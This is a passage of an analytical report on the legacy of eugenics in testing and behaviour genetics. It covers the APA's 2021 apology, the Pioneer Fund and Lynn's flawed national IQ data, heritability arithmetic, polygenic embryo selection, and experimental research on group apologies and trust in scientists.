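The profession's written standards expanded along with these methods. The 1985 edition, which the APA issued with two educational organisations, was the fifth set in about thirty years. It covered the rights of test takers, race and culture, and people whose first language was not English. The 2014 edition made fairness one of three foundations of testing, alongside validity and reliability. Compliance is voluntary, but courts and regulators have drawn on the standards when judging particular tests.

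These reforms were real and useful to test takers. In 1979 publishers could not tell Peckham how Black and white children did on each question, and by 2003 ETS was using that evidence to remove questions. But the original charge was that psychologists had used scores to decide who deserved to be educated, enter the country or have children. The statistics do little to address that charge because they take the test's use as given. The court cases came closer, because Burger put the burden on the employer to justify its use of tests and Peckham looked at what happened to the children after they were tested.

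Asa Hilliard, an educational psychologist who had testified for the children, recalled in *Conflicting Ideas on the Banning of Intelligence Tests* (1987) that Peckham had doubted the value of the special classes as well as the tests, and had hoped that the ban would prompt wider changes. Far fewer parents would have minded how their children were placed if the classes had taught them well, and even a perfectly fair test would have done very little for children sent to a useless class.

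*Special Education Assessment of African American Students* (Calomese, 2022), a memo from California's education department, confirmed that the ban was still in force, although the category of "educable mentally retarded" no longer exists. No court has held a hearing on what would now count as its equivalent. Newer laws forbid schools from relying on any single measure for any child, which is probably better protection than a ban on one kind of test for one race.

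Technical fairness standards therefore answered part of the charge that mental tests were discriminatory and narrowed the rest. Abolishing the tests would not have fully answered it either, because institutions also discriminated without them. Elite colleges in the 1920s used quotas, and Duke Power had kept Black workers in one department for years without testing anybody.

### The APA's apology

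The APA's council approved a formal apology to people of colour on 29 October 2021, according to Old Dominion University. *American Psychological Association apologizes for contributing to systemic racism*, Chavez's CNN report, quotes the association accepting responsibility for "the actions and inactions" of the APA and the whole discipline. Before apologizing, the APA had asked historians at the University of Akron to document the harm, and Faye and colleagues included its failure to act on the calls to end biased testing. They also recorded that in 1997 the APA chose the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who had argued against racial mixing as late as 1972, for a lifetime achievement award. The APA postponed the award after protests, and Cattell withdrew.

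The biologist Jerry Coyne, who dislikes most institutional apologies, gave qualified praise to the APA's in a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, *American Psychological Society apologizes for perpetuating systemic racism* (2021). He noted that the apology gave specific examples and set deadlines, including February 2022 for an audit of the APA's own anti-racism work. These details are easier to check than the promises the human geneticists' society made two years later.

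The Association of Black Psychologists rejected the apology within a month. It said that the APA had not consulted it, and that the official history left out Samuel Cartwright, a doctor who in the 1850s described enslaved people's attempts to escape as a mental disease. It wanted the APA to give up its claim to set universal standards and to let ethnic associations run their own training, licensing and codes of ethics. The APA could have granted only some of this, because American states license psychologists. Still, by 2021 the two sides were so far apart that the Black psychologists, who had asked for a halt to testing in 1968, wanted control of their own profession.

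Some critics thought the apology went too far. Christopher Ferguson, who had sat on the APA's council for three years, resigned his membership at the end of 2021. In *My APA Resignation* (Quillette, 2021), he called the apology and related resolutions "leftist ideology", short on evidence and definitions, though he agreed with the Black psychologists that the apology was probably "performative". Three Black scholars called the apology long overdue in *Time Will Tell* (Diverse: Issues In Higher Education) and complained that people still interpret test scores with little regard for a child's language and circumstances.

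In March 2025 the APA's accreditation commission, under political pressure, suspended several of its diversity requirements for training programmes. Writing as president of the Association of Black Psychologists, Bethea said in *Beyond Performative Justice* that the suspension cast doubt on the sincerity of the APA's apology. The commission described the suspension as temporary, but it came less than four years after the apology, and the psychologists with most reason to distrust the APA had predicted something like it.

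### Admissions tests since 2020

Many American universities stopped requiring the SAT or ACT in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic made the tests hard to take. Most of the highly selective ones have since reinstated the requirement. In June 2026 Columbia became the last Ivy League university to do so, starting with students who apply in the 2027–28 admissions cycle. Leton (2026), in *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*, reports that a faculty review found scores a "useful indicator of potential student success", as Princeton, Cornell and Yale had found earlier. The EDU Ledger's *Why Top Colleges Are Reversing Course on Test-Optional Admissions* (2026) attributes the wider trend to growing worry that students arrive unprepared.

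Universities now defend the tests almost entirely by how well they predict student performance, which is a weaker claim than Cleary's. A test can predict grades well for students overall and still predict them too low for one group, so showing that scores are useful does not show that they are fair. Optional testing also caused distortions. Only 61% of the students Columbia admitted in 2023 had submitted scores, presumably the better ones, and the median rose from 1505 in 2019 to 1540. An applicant whose score was good by ordinary standards could easily have concluded that it was not worth sending.

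The University of California goes further and does not consider scores at all, but it was still debating this policy in the summer of 2026. In May, more than 3,000 of its science, technology, engineering and mathematics faculty signed a letter asking it to reconsider because they were worried about students' mathematics, writing and verbal reasoning, according to Daily Bruin's *UC's consideration of standardized testing return raises preparedness questions* (2026). Their complaint was about what students had learned at school, which is closer to Binet's use of a test than to Terman's. In June the faculty admissions board announced two working groups on the question. In July it indefinitely dropped the timetable for reconsidering the tests, according to Daily Bruin's *UC board rescinds original timeline to reconsider SAT, ACT in admissions* (2026).

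## Behaviour genetics and research on group differences in intelligence

Behaviour geneticists study why people differ, in particular how far differences in behaviour, including intelligence, are associated with differences in genes. Testing companies can avoid this issue when they check whether a question is fair. Of the fields that developed partly within eugenics, behaviour genetics made the least complete break. A fund that American eugenicists set up in 1937 gave money to a psychologist as late as 2021, and the journal it supported is still published. Most behaviour geneticists have wanted nothing to do with either, but for decades their professional association had no good way of dealing with colleagues who were involved with them.

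### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and its conditions, that goes with genetic differences. If V_G is the variance that goes with genes and V_P is the total variance, then

h² = V_G / V_P

Researchers have often used twins to estimate the heritability of IQ, which is the share of the variation in a population's IQ scores that is due to genetic differences. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary, so doubling the difference between the IQ correlations of the two kinds of twins gives a rough estimate. In a 1981 review by Thomas Bouchard and Matthew McGue, the correlation was 0.86 for identical twins raised together and 0.60 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.52. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than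 fraternal twins in ways that affect IQ, but critics dispute this.

A heritability of 0.52 means that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in intelligence within the population studied. It does not mean that about half of anyone's intelligence comes from genes, or that schooling can't change it. It also cannot explain a gap between two groups. Suppose everyone's score is 100, plus or minus 10 for genes and plus or minus 5 for surroundings, and the four combinations are equally common. Group B has the same mix of genes as group A, but something that affects all its members, such as segregated schools, lowers each of their scores by 15 points. Heritability is 0.8 within each group, but the gap between them is entirely environmental.

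| | Genes +10, surroundings +5 | Genes +10, surroundings −5 | Genes −10, surroundings +5 | Genes −10, surroundings −5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 115 | 105 | 95 | 85 | 100 |
| Group B | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 85 |

Within each group, the genetic variance is 100 and the environmental variance is 25, so heritability is 100/125, or 0.8. But the 15-point gap between the groups is entirely environmental. High heritability within groups therefore doesn't show that a gap between them is genetic. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point in 1970 with two plots of corn grown from one bag of seed, one plot in good soil and one in poor.

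An exact formula connects the two quantities. Let t be the share of all the variation in the trait that lies between the groups, and r the share of the genetic variation that does. Then

heritability between groups = heritability within groups × r(1 − t) / t(1 − r)

In the example r is 0, so the heritability of the gap is 0 however high heritability is within groups. To show with the formula that a real gap is genetic, one needs to know r, which is the quantity in dispute.

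Arthur Jensen, who attributed the racial gap in IQ partly to genes, understood this and had a better argument. If heritability is 0.8 and the standard deviation of IQ is 15, the standard deviation of the environmental part is only 15 × √0.2, or 6.7 points. An environmental explanation of a 15-point gap would then require the average Black American to have a worse environment than nearly 99% of white Americans, which Jensen thought implausible. The argument assumes that environments differ between the groups in the same ways that they differ within each group. Discrimination that affects every member of one group equally violates this assumption, because it adds nothing to the variation within either group.

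James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, found a case where this reasoning fails badly. Dutch conscripts tested in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher than those tested in 1952. By Jensen's arithmetic, the earlier conscripts must have had an environment three standard deviations worse than the later ones did. Thirty years is far too short for genetic change to explain the gain, so the cause must have been environmental, whether or not anyone can identify the specific factors.

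### Jensen and the Pioneer Fund

Jensen made his argument in a 1969 *Harvard Educational Review* article that began "Compensatory education has been tried and it apparently has failed." He put the heritability of IQ at about 0.8 and called a genetic contribution to the racial gap "a not unreasonable hypothesis". Part of his evidence came from the English psychologist Cyril Burt, whose figures soon proved unreliable. Leon Kamin noticed that Burt's correlation for identical twins raised apart had stayed at 0.771 while the number of twins grew from 21 pairs to 53. American human geneticists worried about Jensen but issued no statement, according to their society's minutes.

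Jensen later accepted grants from the Pioneer Fund. According to Sear, a bequest from Wickliffe Draper endowed this American foundation, which supported the study and promotion of "race betterment". Its founders included Harry Laughlin, whose work had influenced the German sterilisation law, and the reformer Frederick Osborn. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Henry Garrett helped to distribute its money. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Pioneer Fund*, some of the money went to an association of academics who defended segregation in the United States and apartheid in South Africa.

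The fund also supported *Mankind Quarterly*, whose founders included Reginald Ruggles Gates, who believed that humans comprised more than one species, and Corrado Gini, the Italian statistician who devised the Gini coefficient.

Pioneer grants also helped pay for much better work, including Bouchard's Minnesota study of twins raised apart. It reported in 1990 that about 70% of the variation in IQ was associated with genetic differences, close to Burt's discredited figure. A eugenic funder doesn't make a twin correlation wrong, but it does affect which questions researchers can afford to study, and Pioneer was unusually willing to pay for comparisons between races.

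J. Philippe Rushton, a psychologist at the University of Western Ontario who directed the fund until his death in 2012, made the most extreme of these comparisons. He borrowed terms from evolutionary biology to rank three supposed races on one scale of intelligence, lawfulness and sexual restraint. Pioneer paid to post his book to academics, including Sear when she was a graduate student. When she was surprised to see him presenting at a conference, a senior member of the society told her it should not judge the quality of its members' work. Two journals have retracted six of his papers since 2020 and his old department has publicly rejected his theory, but by then his work had more than 21,000 citations.

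Richard Lynn, a psychologist at Ulster University, ran the fund next. HOPE not hate's *Read our full investigation about the Human Diversity Foundation* reports that one of his first acts was to award himself $1.2 million, and that in 2021 the fund made a single grant of $11,000. HOPE not hate is a British advocacy group, but its reporter met the people involved while undercover. Its *Polygenic Scores* identifies the fund's successor as the Human Diversity Foundation, which is led by Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish writer on race and intelligence, and controls *Mankind Quarterly*. Andrew Conru, a technology entrepreneur who had given the foundation $1.3 million, cut ties after the investigation. In April 2025 the foundation renamed itself Polygenic Scores, after a standard tool in genetics.

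### *The Bell Curve* and the statement of 1994

Most Americans came across these ideas through *The Bell Curve* (1994), by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray. The book argued that intelligence increasingly decides who succeeds in America. Herrnstein and Murray thought it "highly likely" that genes and environment both contributed to the racial gap in intelligence, and called themselves agnostic about the proportions. Sear slightly overstates this when she says the book claimed innate racial differences in intelligence. Their policy advice was closer to the old eugenics. They complained that welfare encouraged "the wrong women" to have babies and wanted the government to stop paying it.

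The book also relied heavily on Pioneer-funded research. The journalist Charles Lane counted seventeen contributors to *Mankind Quarterly* in its bibliography. A reader who didn't know of this connection would have taken these researchers for an ordinary cross-section of the field.

In December 1994, while critics were attacking the book, the *Wall Street Journal* printed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a list of 25 conclusions drafted by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. She invited 131 researchers to sign it, and 52 did. Much of the list was and is conventional, including the conclusions that IQ tests predict school and job performance and that heritability within groups is between 0.4 and 0.8. It stated that there was no definitive answer on the cause of the racial gap, and that the reasons for differences between groups could be unlike those for differences within them. The signatories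 included Robert Plomin, perhaps the world's best-known behaviour geneticist, and also Jensen, Lynn and Rushton. Readers who accepted the list as the consensus could not tell from it that some signatories' views went much further than the text.

An American Psychological Association task force chaired by Ulric Neisser took up the same subject in 1996. It agreed that the tests predict grades and that the gap was real. But it found "certainly no such support for a genetic interpretation" of the gap, and added that environmental explanations also had little direct evidence.

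### Lynn's national scores

In 2002 Lynn and the Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published *IQ and the Wealth of Nations*, which gave an average IQ for most countries and argued that poor countries are poor partly because their people are genetically less intelligent. Researchers in economics, public health and psychology then used the figures as ready-made data. One author found that each extra point of national IQ was associated with over a year more of female life expectancy.

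Sear checked the studies behind the figures. Ethiopia's average of 63, a score in the range of intellectual disability, came from 250 fifteen-year-olds who had emigrated to Israel. Angola's came from 19 people, and the source recorded nothing about them except that they did not have malaria. In the 2019 version, about two-thirds of the samples contained only children, and the compilers themselves classified only a third as national. Several of the original studies included warnings against comparing their results with other populations. These errors do not cancel out, because the samples are worst in the poorest countries. The 2019 version still put the average for sub-Saharan Africa at 70, and its last chapter discussed the implications for positive and negative eugenics.

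In 2010, the Dutch methodologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues tried and failed to reproduce the low African IQ averages, and described Lynn's selection of studies as unsystematic. In Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, Wicherts says that Lynn's successor, David Becker, has since fixed some of the problems but the database still has the main ones.

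Journals acted slowly. In 2020 researchers retracted their own *Psychological Science* article, which had used national IQs to explain homicide rates. A critic then asked Richard Haier, the editor of *Intelligence* and a signatory of the 1994 statement, to retract a paper that Lynn had co-written, but Haier declined, according to Replication Index's *Statues are falling, but intelligence researchers cling to their racist past* (2020). Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024) reported that the Royal Society's *Proceedings B* had that year withdrawn a 2010 study that found infectious disease to be the best predictor of national IQ. *Cross-Cultural Research* withdrew another paper in November 2025. By then Sear had listed 174 studies that used the data and had written to 18 journals, but the 2024 and 2025 retractions were the only ones she had obtained.

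One researcher on Sear's list told Retraction Watch that people in developing countries are far from these debates and under pressure to publish. The researcher had since stopped using the data. Many others on the list were probably careless rather than ideologically committed. Sear wants journals to retract all the papers, because each one seems to make further use of the data look acceptable. Retraction is right where a paper's conclusion depends on the national scores, but a correction would be enough where the scores are one control variable among many and the result holds without them.

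Elsevier, which publishes *Intelligence* and printed more than 100 of Lynn's papers, announced a review in December 2024 and said about a year later that it was "nearing completion". In January 2025 Elsevier replaced Haier, who was retiring, with two editors from outside the field, ignoring his suggestions and those of the researchers' own society, according to Mindimage's *The unfortunate appointment process for the editorship of the journal Intelligence*. Much of the editorial board resigned. *Are Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates*, published in Aporia, a magazine linked to Kirkegaard's foundation, blames Sear's campaign and argues that Lynn was hardly a white supremacist, since he ranked East Asians highest. That argument doesn't address the weakness of his data, which included a sample of only 19 people for Angola.

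The same people met regularly at the London Conference on Intelligence, the private gathering whose exposure in 2018 led UCL to examine its eugenic past. An honorary lecturer organised the series, and one speaker paid for the 2017 trip partly with a Pioneer grant. UCL's separate enquiry into the meetings found that several talks dealt with racial differences in intelligence and some explicitly with eugenics. The front page of the 2016 programme quoted the psychologist Edward Thorndike on how selective breeding could improve people's capacity "to learn, to keep sane, to cherish justice". In their defence, the participants said that many of the talks reported work from mainstream journals. This was true, and a large part of Sear's complaint is that mainstream journals publish such work.

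### The argument for open inquiry

The psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams defended the study of group differences in *Nature* in 2009 without defending Lynn. They argued that when colleagues, editors and funders rule out a question, nobody can trust the accepted answer. If journals print only environmental explanations of the racial gap, a sceptic has no reason to believe them, even if they are true.

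Their best example is Flynn, a socialist and civil rights campaigner who believed that the gap was environmental and spent years on Jensen's evidence to refute it properly. That work led him to discover how far scores had risen over time, which is still the most damaging fact for Jensen's argument. Flynn maintained to the end of his life that he would never have found it if people had silenced Jensen. He also thought that a taboo leaves the subject to people who don't mind breaking it, and that they are seldom the best scientists. Sear, who is on the other side of most of these disputes, says something similar about the demographers and biologists who looked away.

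Theodosius Dobzhansky argued that human equality is an ethical principle rather than a biological finding, because people do not have to be alike to have equal rights. Someone who believes this has less to fear from research on group differences than someone who thinks justice depends on the results.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher replies that where the evidence is bound to be ambiguous and much of the public already believes that disadvantaged groups are innately less intelligent, people will take weak support for that belief as proof, and those who already have least will be harmed. That seems a good reason to demand very strong evidence before publishing, but not to forbid the question. Present methods are also poorly suited to the question. Genetic scores predict less well outside the populations in which researchers built them, and nobody can randomly assign children to be Black or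 white in America. Flynn's example is a reason to protect people who test the claim, but not to defend a dataset that fails the tests.

Cleveland State University dismissed Bryan Pesta, the psychologist who received Pioneer's $11,000, after colleagues complained about a study of genetic ancestry and IQ. He said the university had violated his academic freedom, but a US appeals court rejected his case in November 2025 because he had misled the National Institutes of Health about how he would use its genetic data, a problem that the defence of open inquiry does not address.

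### The association and its president

Behaviour geneticists founded the Behavior Genetics Association in 1970, a year after Jensen's article, and made Dobzhansky, then still on the board of the American Eugenics Society, its first president. In the sociologist Aaron Panofsky's account, *Misbehaving Science* (2014), the founders wanted to bring geneticists, psychologists and animal researchers into a single field that avoided race. Jensen's article ended that plan. Critics attacked all of behaviour genetics along with him, and many in the field defended his right to speak even when they disagreed with him. Geneticists who had lent the field their authority gradually left, and the psychologists who remained came to regard outside criticism as political.

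Panofsky thinks scandals kept recurring because the field was small, its members worked in scattered groups, and no one had enough authority to discipline anyone else. A provocative claim brought attention and did little harm to its author's standing among colleagues. The explanation is persuasive, but it fits some members better than others, since many behaviour geneticists spent their careers on schizophrenia or alcoholism and never wrote about race.

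In 1995 Glayde Whitney, a psychologist at Florida State University who studied taste in mice, used his presidential address to the Behavior Genetics Association in Richmond, Virginia, to argue that genes might explain part of the difference in murder rates between Black and white Americans. Some members walked out. The executive committee said that he had not spoken for the association but neither censured nor expelled him, and committee members who wanted stronger action resigned. Three years later Whitney wrote the foreword to the autobiography of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke.

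A younger group, the Social Science Genetic Association Consortium, found a more practical method. Since 2013 it has published a long list of questions and answers alongside its main studies, which search the DNA of very large samples for variants associated with education. Its first study covered more than 100,000 people, and each of the strongest variants was associated with about one extra month of schooling. The consortium explains in its answers that there is no gene for education, and that genetic scores cannot show why ethnic groups differ.

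These explanations help journalists and honest readers, but they don't stop people who understand the warning and ignore it. Davide Piffer, a researcher who worked with Kirkegaard's foundation, has used such scores to compare whole populations. HOPE not hate reports that the gunman who murdered ten people in Buffalo in 2022 cited one of Piffer's papers.

In June 2025 the Behavior Genetics Association published its *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research*, which condemned using the field to support claims about "socially defined groups". It said that heritability estimates can change with the environment, and that differences in these estimates between groups may come from technical faults or from the groups' environments. It also argued that most human genetic variation lies within populations. This is true, but it can't by itself rule out an average difference in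 a particular trait.

Six members of a committee on public science wrote the statement, which admits that mainstream academics took part in eugenics and scientific racism, "particularly before the mid-20th century". It names nobody, not even the association's president in 1995. Most of the pressure for change seems to come from younger researchers. University of Oxford's *Early Career Researchers Propose Ethical Best Practices* describes another group's proposal, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, that the whole field respond more actively to race-based genetics and to companies that sell embryo selection for IQ.

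### Choosing embryos

Fertility clinics have long tested embryos for serious conditions caused by a single gene. Polygenic screening gives each embryo a score that adds up the small effects of many variants. The first companies to sell it screened only for disease. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Nucleus Genomics began offering in mid-2025 to predict height, eye colour and IQ from data that another company had collected, and a rival, Herasight, followed within weeks. That autumn Nucleus put up posters in the New York subway with the slogan "Have a smarter baby".

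By May 2026 the service cost up to $50,000 on top of fertility treatment, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Orchid, a third company, still sold only health predictions. The companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and that at least dozens of children had been born.

How much a couple can gain depends on the number of embryos and on how well the score works among siblings. A score can predict IQ among strangers partly because it also picks out families with more money or education, and that part is useless for choosing between two embryos of the same couple. If δ is the rise in IQ, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation of the score among siblings, then the best-scoring of n embryos should on average beat one chosen at random by

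gain = cₙ × 0.71 × δ × 15 points

Here cₙ is how many standard deviations above the average the best of n embryos is expected to score. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The 0.71 is there because siblings' scores vary less than strangers' do.

Estimates of δ differ a good deal. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, by Herasight's scientists, reported 0.355 in 4,642 pairs of British siblings. In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), Wolfram, Moore and colleagues, also at Herasight, raised it to about 0.45 by correcting for the unreliability of short tests. They found that the score kept 88% of its strength among siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, by Lin, Procopio, Plomin and colleagues at King's College London, found that other scores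 lost about half of theirs. Earlier scores were also weaker before this loss. PsyPost's *How well can genetic scores predict IQ?* reports a pooled correlation of only 0.25 across nine samples, and halving that for siblings gives 0.125.

| Score | δ | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores, halved for siblings | 0.125 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Herasight, as measured | 0.355 | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
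| Herasight, corrected for test error | 0.45 | 5.6 points | 7.3 points |

For comparison, siblings who grow up together differ by about 12 IQ points on average. The table also overstates the likely gain, because many couples have fewer than five usable embryos and the highest-scoring one may not lead to a birth. Wolfram and colleagues found about two-thirds of the effect for African Americans, so a Black couple would pay the same price for a smaller expected gain.

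According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), Nucleus projected a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos in November 2026. If that is the distance from the highest to the lowest, the gain over a random choice is half of it, or about 7 points. Customers without a test would rarely choose the lowest-scoring embryo, so the larger number suits advertising but overstates what most of them would gain.

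The professional bodies for American medical geneticists and fertility doctors say the scores are not reliable enough to use. Susan Klugman, a former president of the medical geneticists' college, told NPR that parents could unknowingly select for a disease along with the trait they want. Wolfram and colleagues found no evidence of much harm of that kind, and the company's sibling data are stronger than critics sometimes acknowledge. But no one has yet followed the children to see whether the predictions were accurate.

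### Eugenics or reproductive choice

The companies present the service as an ordinary parental decision. Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who works for Herasight and co-wrote its 2026 paper, argues in Soufi's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that people already influence their children's genes when they choose a partner. That is true, and most people would not want a government to forbid that choice. But the word "eugenics" is hard to dismiss as an opponents' slur, since Anomaly himself published an article in 2018 titled "Defending eugenics".

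Critics on the left and right use the word "eugenics" for embryo screening. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the business "consumer eugenics". In *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, the science writer Ball (2026) applies the term literally, yet sees little wrong with parents avoiding passing on a lethal condition. He objects to the pressure created by slogans such as "Have your best baby", which imply that parents who decline have settled for less. Selecting embryos for intelligence is illegal in Britain, but he doubts the rules would stop parents who had the scoring done abroad.

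A couple choosing between their own embryos are not eugenicists by Sear's definition. Max Reilly, a Herasight customer in Canada, told NPR that he mainly wanted to spare a child Alzheimer's disease and also liked the idea of one who was "a little bit sharper". A few hundred births after such selection cannot change a population. Still, the arrangement resembles Osborn's plan for eugenics through private choices, with no official deciding who was fit. The $50,000 price limits who can use the service, and the companies choose which traits to score.

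James Tabery, the bioethicist who traced Utah's sterilisations, is more worried about the children. He told NPR that parents who have paid to select for intelligence may blame a child who does badly at school, although the genetic score could only have shifted the odds by a few points.

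## What experiments and surveys show about apologies, corrections and trust

Many of the organisations that apologised for eugenics hoped to regain trust, but no study seems to have measured trust in a field before and after it apologised or changed its name. The closest evidence comes from experiments involving other apologies and other scientists, and from how wronged groups responded when researchers next wanted their help.

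### Apologies between groups

Apologies usually help between two people but are less reliable between groups. *Emotional responses to intergroup apology mediate intergroup forgiveness and retribution* (Leonard, Mackie and Smith, 2011) describes Philpot and Hornsey's 2008 experiments as the first systematic tests of apologies between groups. Participants read about wrongs that outsiders had done to their group, such as a drug company whose unethical conduct had harmed Australians. The offenders either apologised or made no comment. Participants who read an apology were more satisfied and thought the offenders more remorseful, but they were no more forgiving.

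Leonard and colleagues found that an apology helped in a study of 95 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The students read a letter, supposedly by their professors, that called them spoiled and unintelligent. Those who then learned that the professors had apologised became less angry and less keen to see them punished, and were more forgiving than students who heard of no apology. But an insult is a much smaller wrong than sterilisation, and the professors could apologise themselves. Apologies for eugenics mostly come from people who took no part in it, often after the victims have died. In Berlin in 2001, Jona Laks said she had no authority to forgive on behalf of the dead.

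One experiment tested President Bill Clinton's 1997 apology for the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left 399 Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis for up to forty years. Researchers showed 145 African Americans either a short statement honouring the survivors or one of five versions of the apology, each with one more element than the last, such as an admission of injustice. On a seven-point scale, ratings of Clinton's remorse rose from 4.4 without an apology to 5.7 with the fullest one, and belief that the government had affirmed standards of justice rose from 4.2 to about 5.3. Trust in the government rose only from 3.5 to 4.0 and forgiveness from 4.1 to 4.5, and chance could easily explain both differences. With about 24 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so it may have missed a modest gain in trust.

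*Embodied remorse* (Hornsey, Wohl and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,818 people, on public apologies in which the speaker knelt or cried. These displays made the speaker seem more remorseful but had a negligible effect on forgiveness.

An apology can also fail because the audience never hears of it or has heard too many. Philpot and Hornsey (*Memory for intergroup apologies and its relationship with forgiveness*) surveyed people in three countries that had suffered from Japanese aggression in the Second World War, and found that more of them wrongly believed Japan had never apologised than knew that it had. If a government's apology is so easy to miss, few people outside genetics are likely to have noticed the one that American human geneticists made in 2023. Okimoto, Wenzel and Hornsey (*Apologies Demanded yet Devalued*) asked 128 people about Japan's wartime treatment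 of prisoners from their own side. Participants who had first read that political apologies were now common wanted an apology more than other participants did, but valued it less. The geneticists' apology came after several others for eugenics and racism, which may have reduced its value.

*Perceived warmth of offending group moderates the effect of intergroup apologies* reports four experiments, with about a thousand participants in total, in which the effect of an apology on forgiveness depended on how warm the offending group already seemed. A profession that people see as cold would therefore gain less from apologising, although it probably needs the goodwill more.

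Forgiveness may be the wrong test of an apology, because people can want the record corrected without wanting to forgive anyone. *When the Underdog Apologizes* (Semenescu, 2026), a study that also summarises earlier research, reports that 93% of Aboriginal Australians rated their government's apology for its abuses as very important, and 80% thought it necessary for friendly relations.

### Making amends

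Practical amends seem to count for more than words. *Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies with 300 Americans in total. Participants read 16 short stories in which a powerful person, such as an athlete or chief executive, did something prejudiced and then apologised, made amends, did both or did neither. In one story, a famous musician underpaid the only technician of colour on her staff. The musician's amends were a bonus for the lost wages, a raise, and a review to find other racial gaps in pay.

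In the first study, with 100 people, an apology improved ratings of the offender's response by 0.65 standard deviations and amends improved them by 0.97. An apology raised ratings by about 1.3 points if the offender did nothing else, but by only about 0.45 if the offender had also made amends. Amends alone raised them by about 1.7 points. Amends, but not apologies, also made the original harm seem slightly less serious and less intentional.

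These were imaginary offences by individuals, judged by onlookers rather than victims. Still, the results suggest that University College London's promise to improve conditions for disabled staff and students, if kept, will matter more than its expression of "deep regret". The American Psychological Association made its 2021 apology easier to test by attaching deadlines.

### Scientists who correct themselves

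Scientists often avoid admitting mistakes because they fear for their reputations. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) tested whether this fear is justified by showing 337 German-speaking volunteers an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr Romberg, who either doubted one of his old studies or stood by it. He then said he would adopt none, some or many of the reforms meant to make research more open. Admitting doubt made him seem slightly more honest and well-meaning, and no less expert. Promising reform mattered much more. On a six-point scale, volunteers rated the credibility of his future work at about 2.9 when he refused the reforms and about 4.2 when he accepted some or many.

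That design could not distinguish a reward for admitting doubt from a penalty for denying it, so the second experiment added neutral versions. It had 365 volunteers. The results on self-criticism include 288 of them, and the results on reform include 322.

| What the scientist said | Integrity and goodwill (1–6) | Credibility of future work (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Had no doubts about his old findings | 4.23 | 3.63 |
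| Did not mention doubts | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| Had some doubts | 5.00 | 4.28 |
| Would not adopt reforms | 4.03 | 3.46 |
| Was undecided about reforms | 4.38 | 3.76 |
| Would adopt reforms | 4.98 | 4.31 |

Readers trusted a scientist less when he called his findings definite. Admitting doubts brought no statistically significant gain in trust over not mentioning them, but readers of the neutral interview had no reason to think there was anything to admit. Geneticists and psychologists are in a different position because historians have published the evidence about their fields' past. For them, the more relevant comparison is between admitting and denying, and readers clearly placed more trust in the scientist who admitted doubts.

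Altenmüller and colleagues' results have limits. Most of the volunteers were women, and 90% of those in the second experiment were students or graduates. In the first experiment, the team dropped 184 of the 521 people who finished, 105 of them because they had misunderstood what Dr Romberg said about his doubts or plans. His mistakes had hurt nobody. More worryingly, a promise of some reforms earned as much trust as a promise of many, so the public may reward a field as much for announcing modest changes as for making thorough ones.

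Trust in one scientist may not extend to a whole field. Altenmüller and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people learned about reforms across psychology. Trust in the field did not change in the first study and fell in the second. The researchers in the second study suggested that participants were surprised that psychologists were not already working that way, or thought the reforms too weak.

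One reason for the difference may be that a board, unlike a person, speaks for thousands of members who may disagree. In Semenescu's own experiment, about half of the 178 ethnic Romanians read an article in which representatives of the Roma minority apologised. Those who thought the representatives typical of the Roma were more trusting and forgiving. The Roma were enslaved in Romania for centuries, so the experiment is a poor model of an apology by a powerful profession. But the result fits what happened in psychology, where Black psychologists rejected an apology from a larger rival association and one of its former council members resigned over it.

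### Taking a political side

Professional societies often stayed silent about eugenics or race because they feared they would lose authority by taking a public position. The best test of that fear is *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023). In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump for US president. In the summer of 2021, Zhang surveyed 4,260 American adults, showing half a summary of the endorsement and the other half a notice about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 who supported one of the two candidates. The table gives the endorsement's effects in standard deviations.

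| Opinion | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* gives informed advice | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased on contentious issues | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists give informed advice | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased on contentious issues | −0.16 | +0.02 |

Among Biden supporters, only the first change was statistically significant. The endorsement also affected behaviour. When Zhang offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants, the share of Trump supporters who asked for the one from *Nature* fell from 37% to 23%. The endorsement did not measurably change opinions of either candidate.

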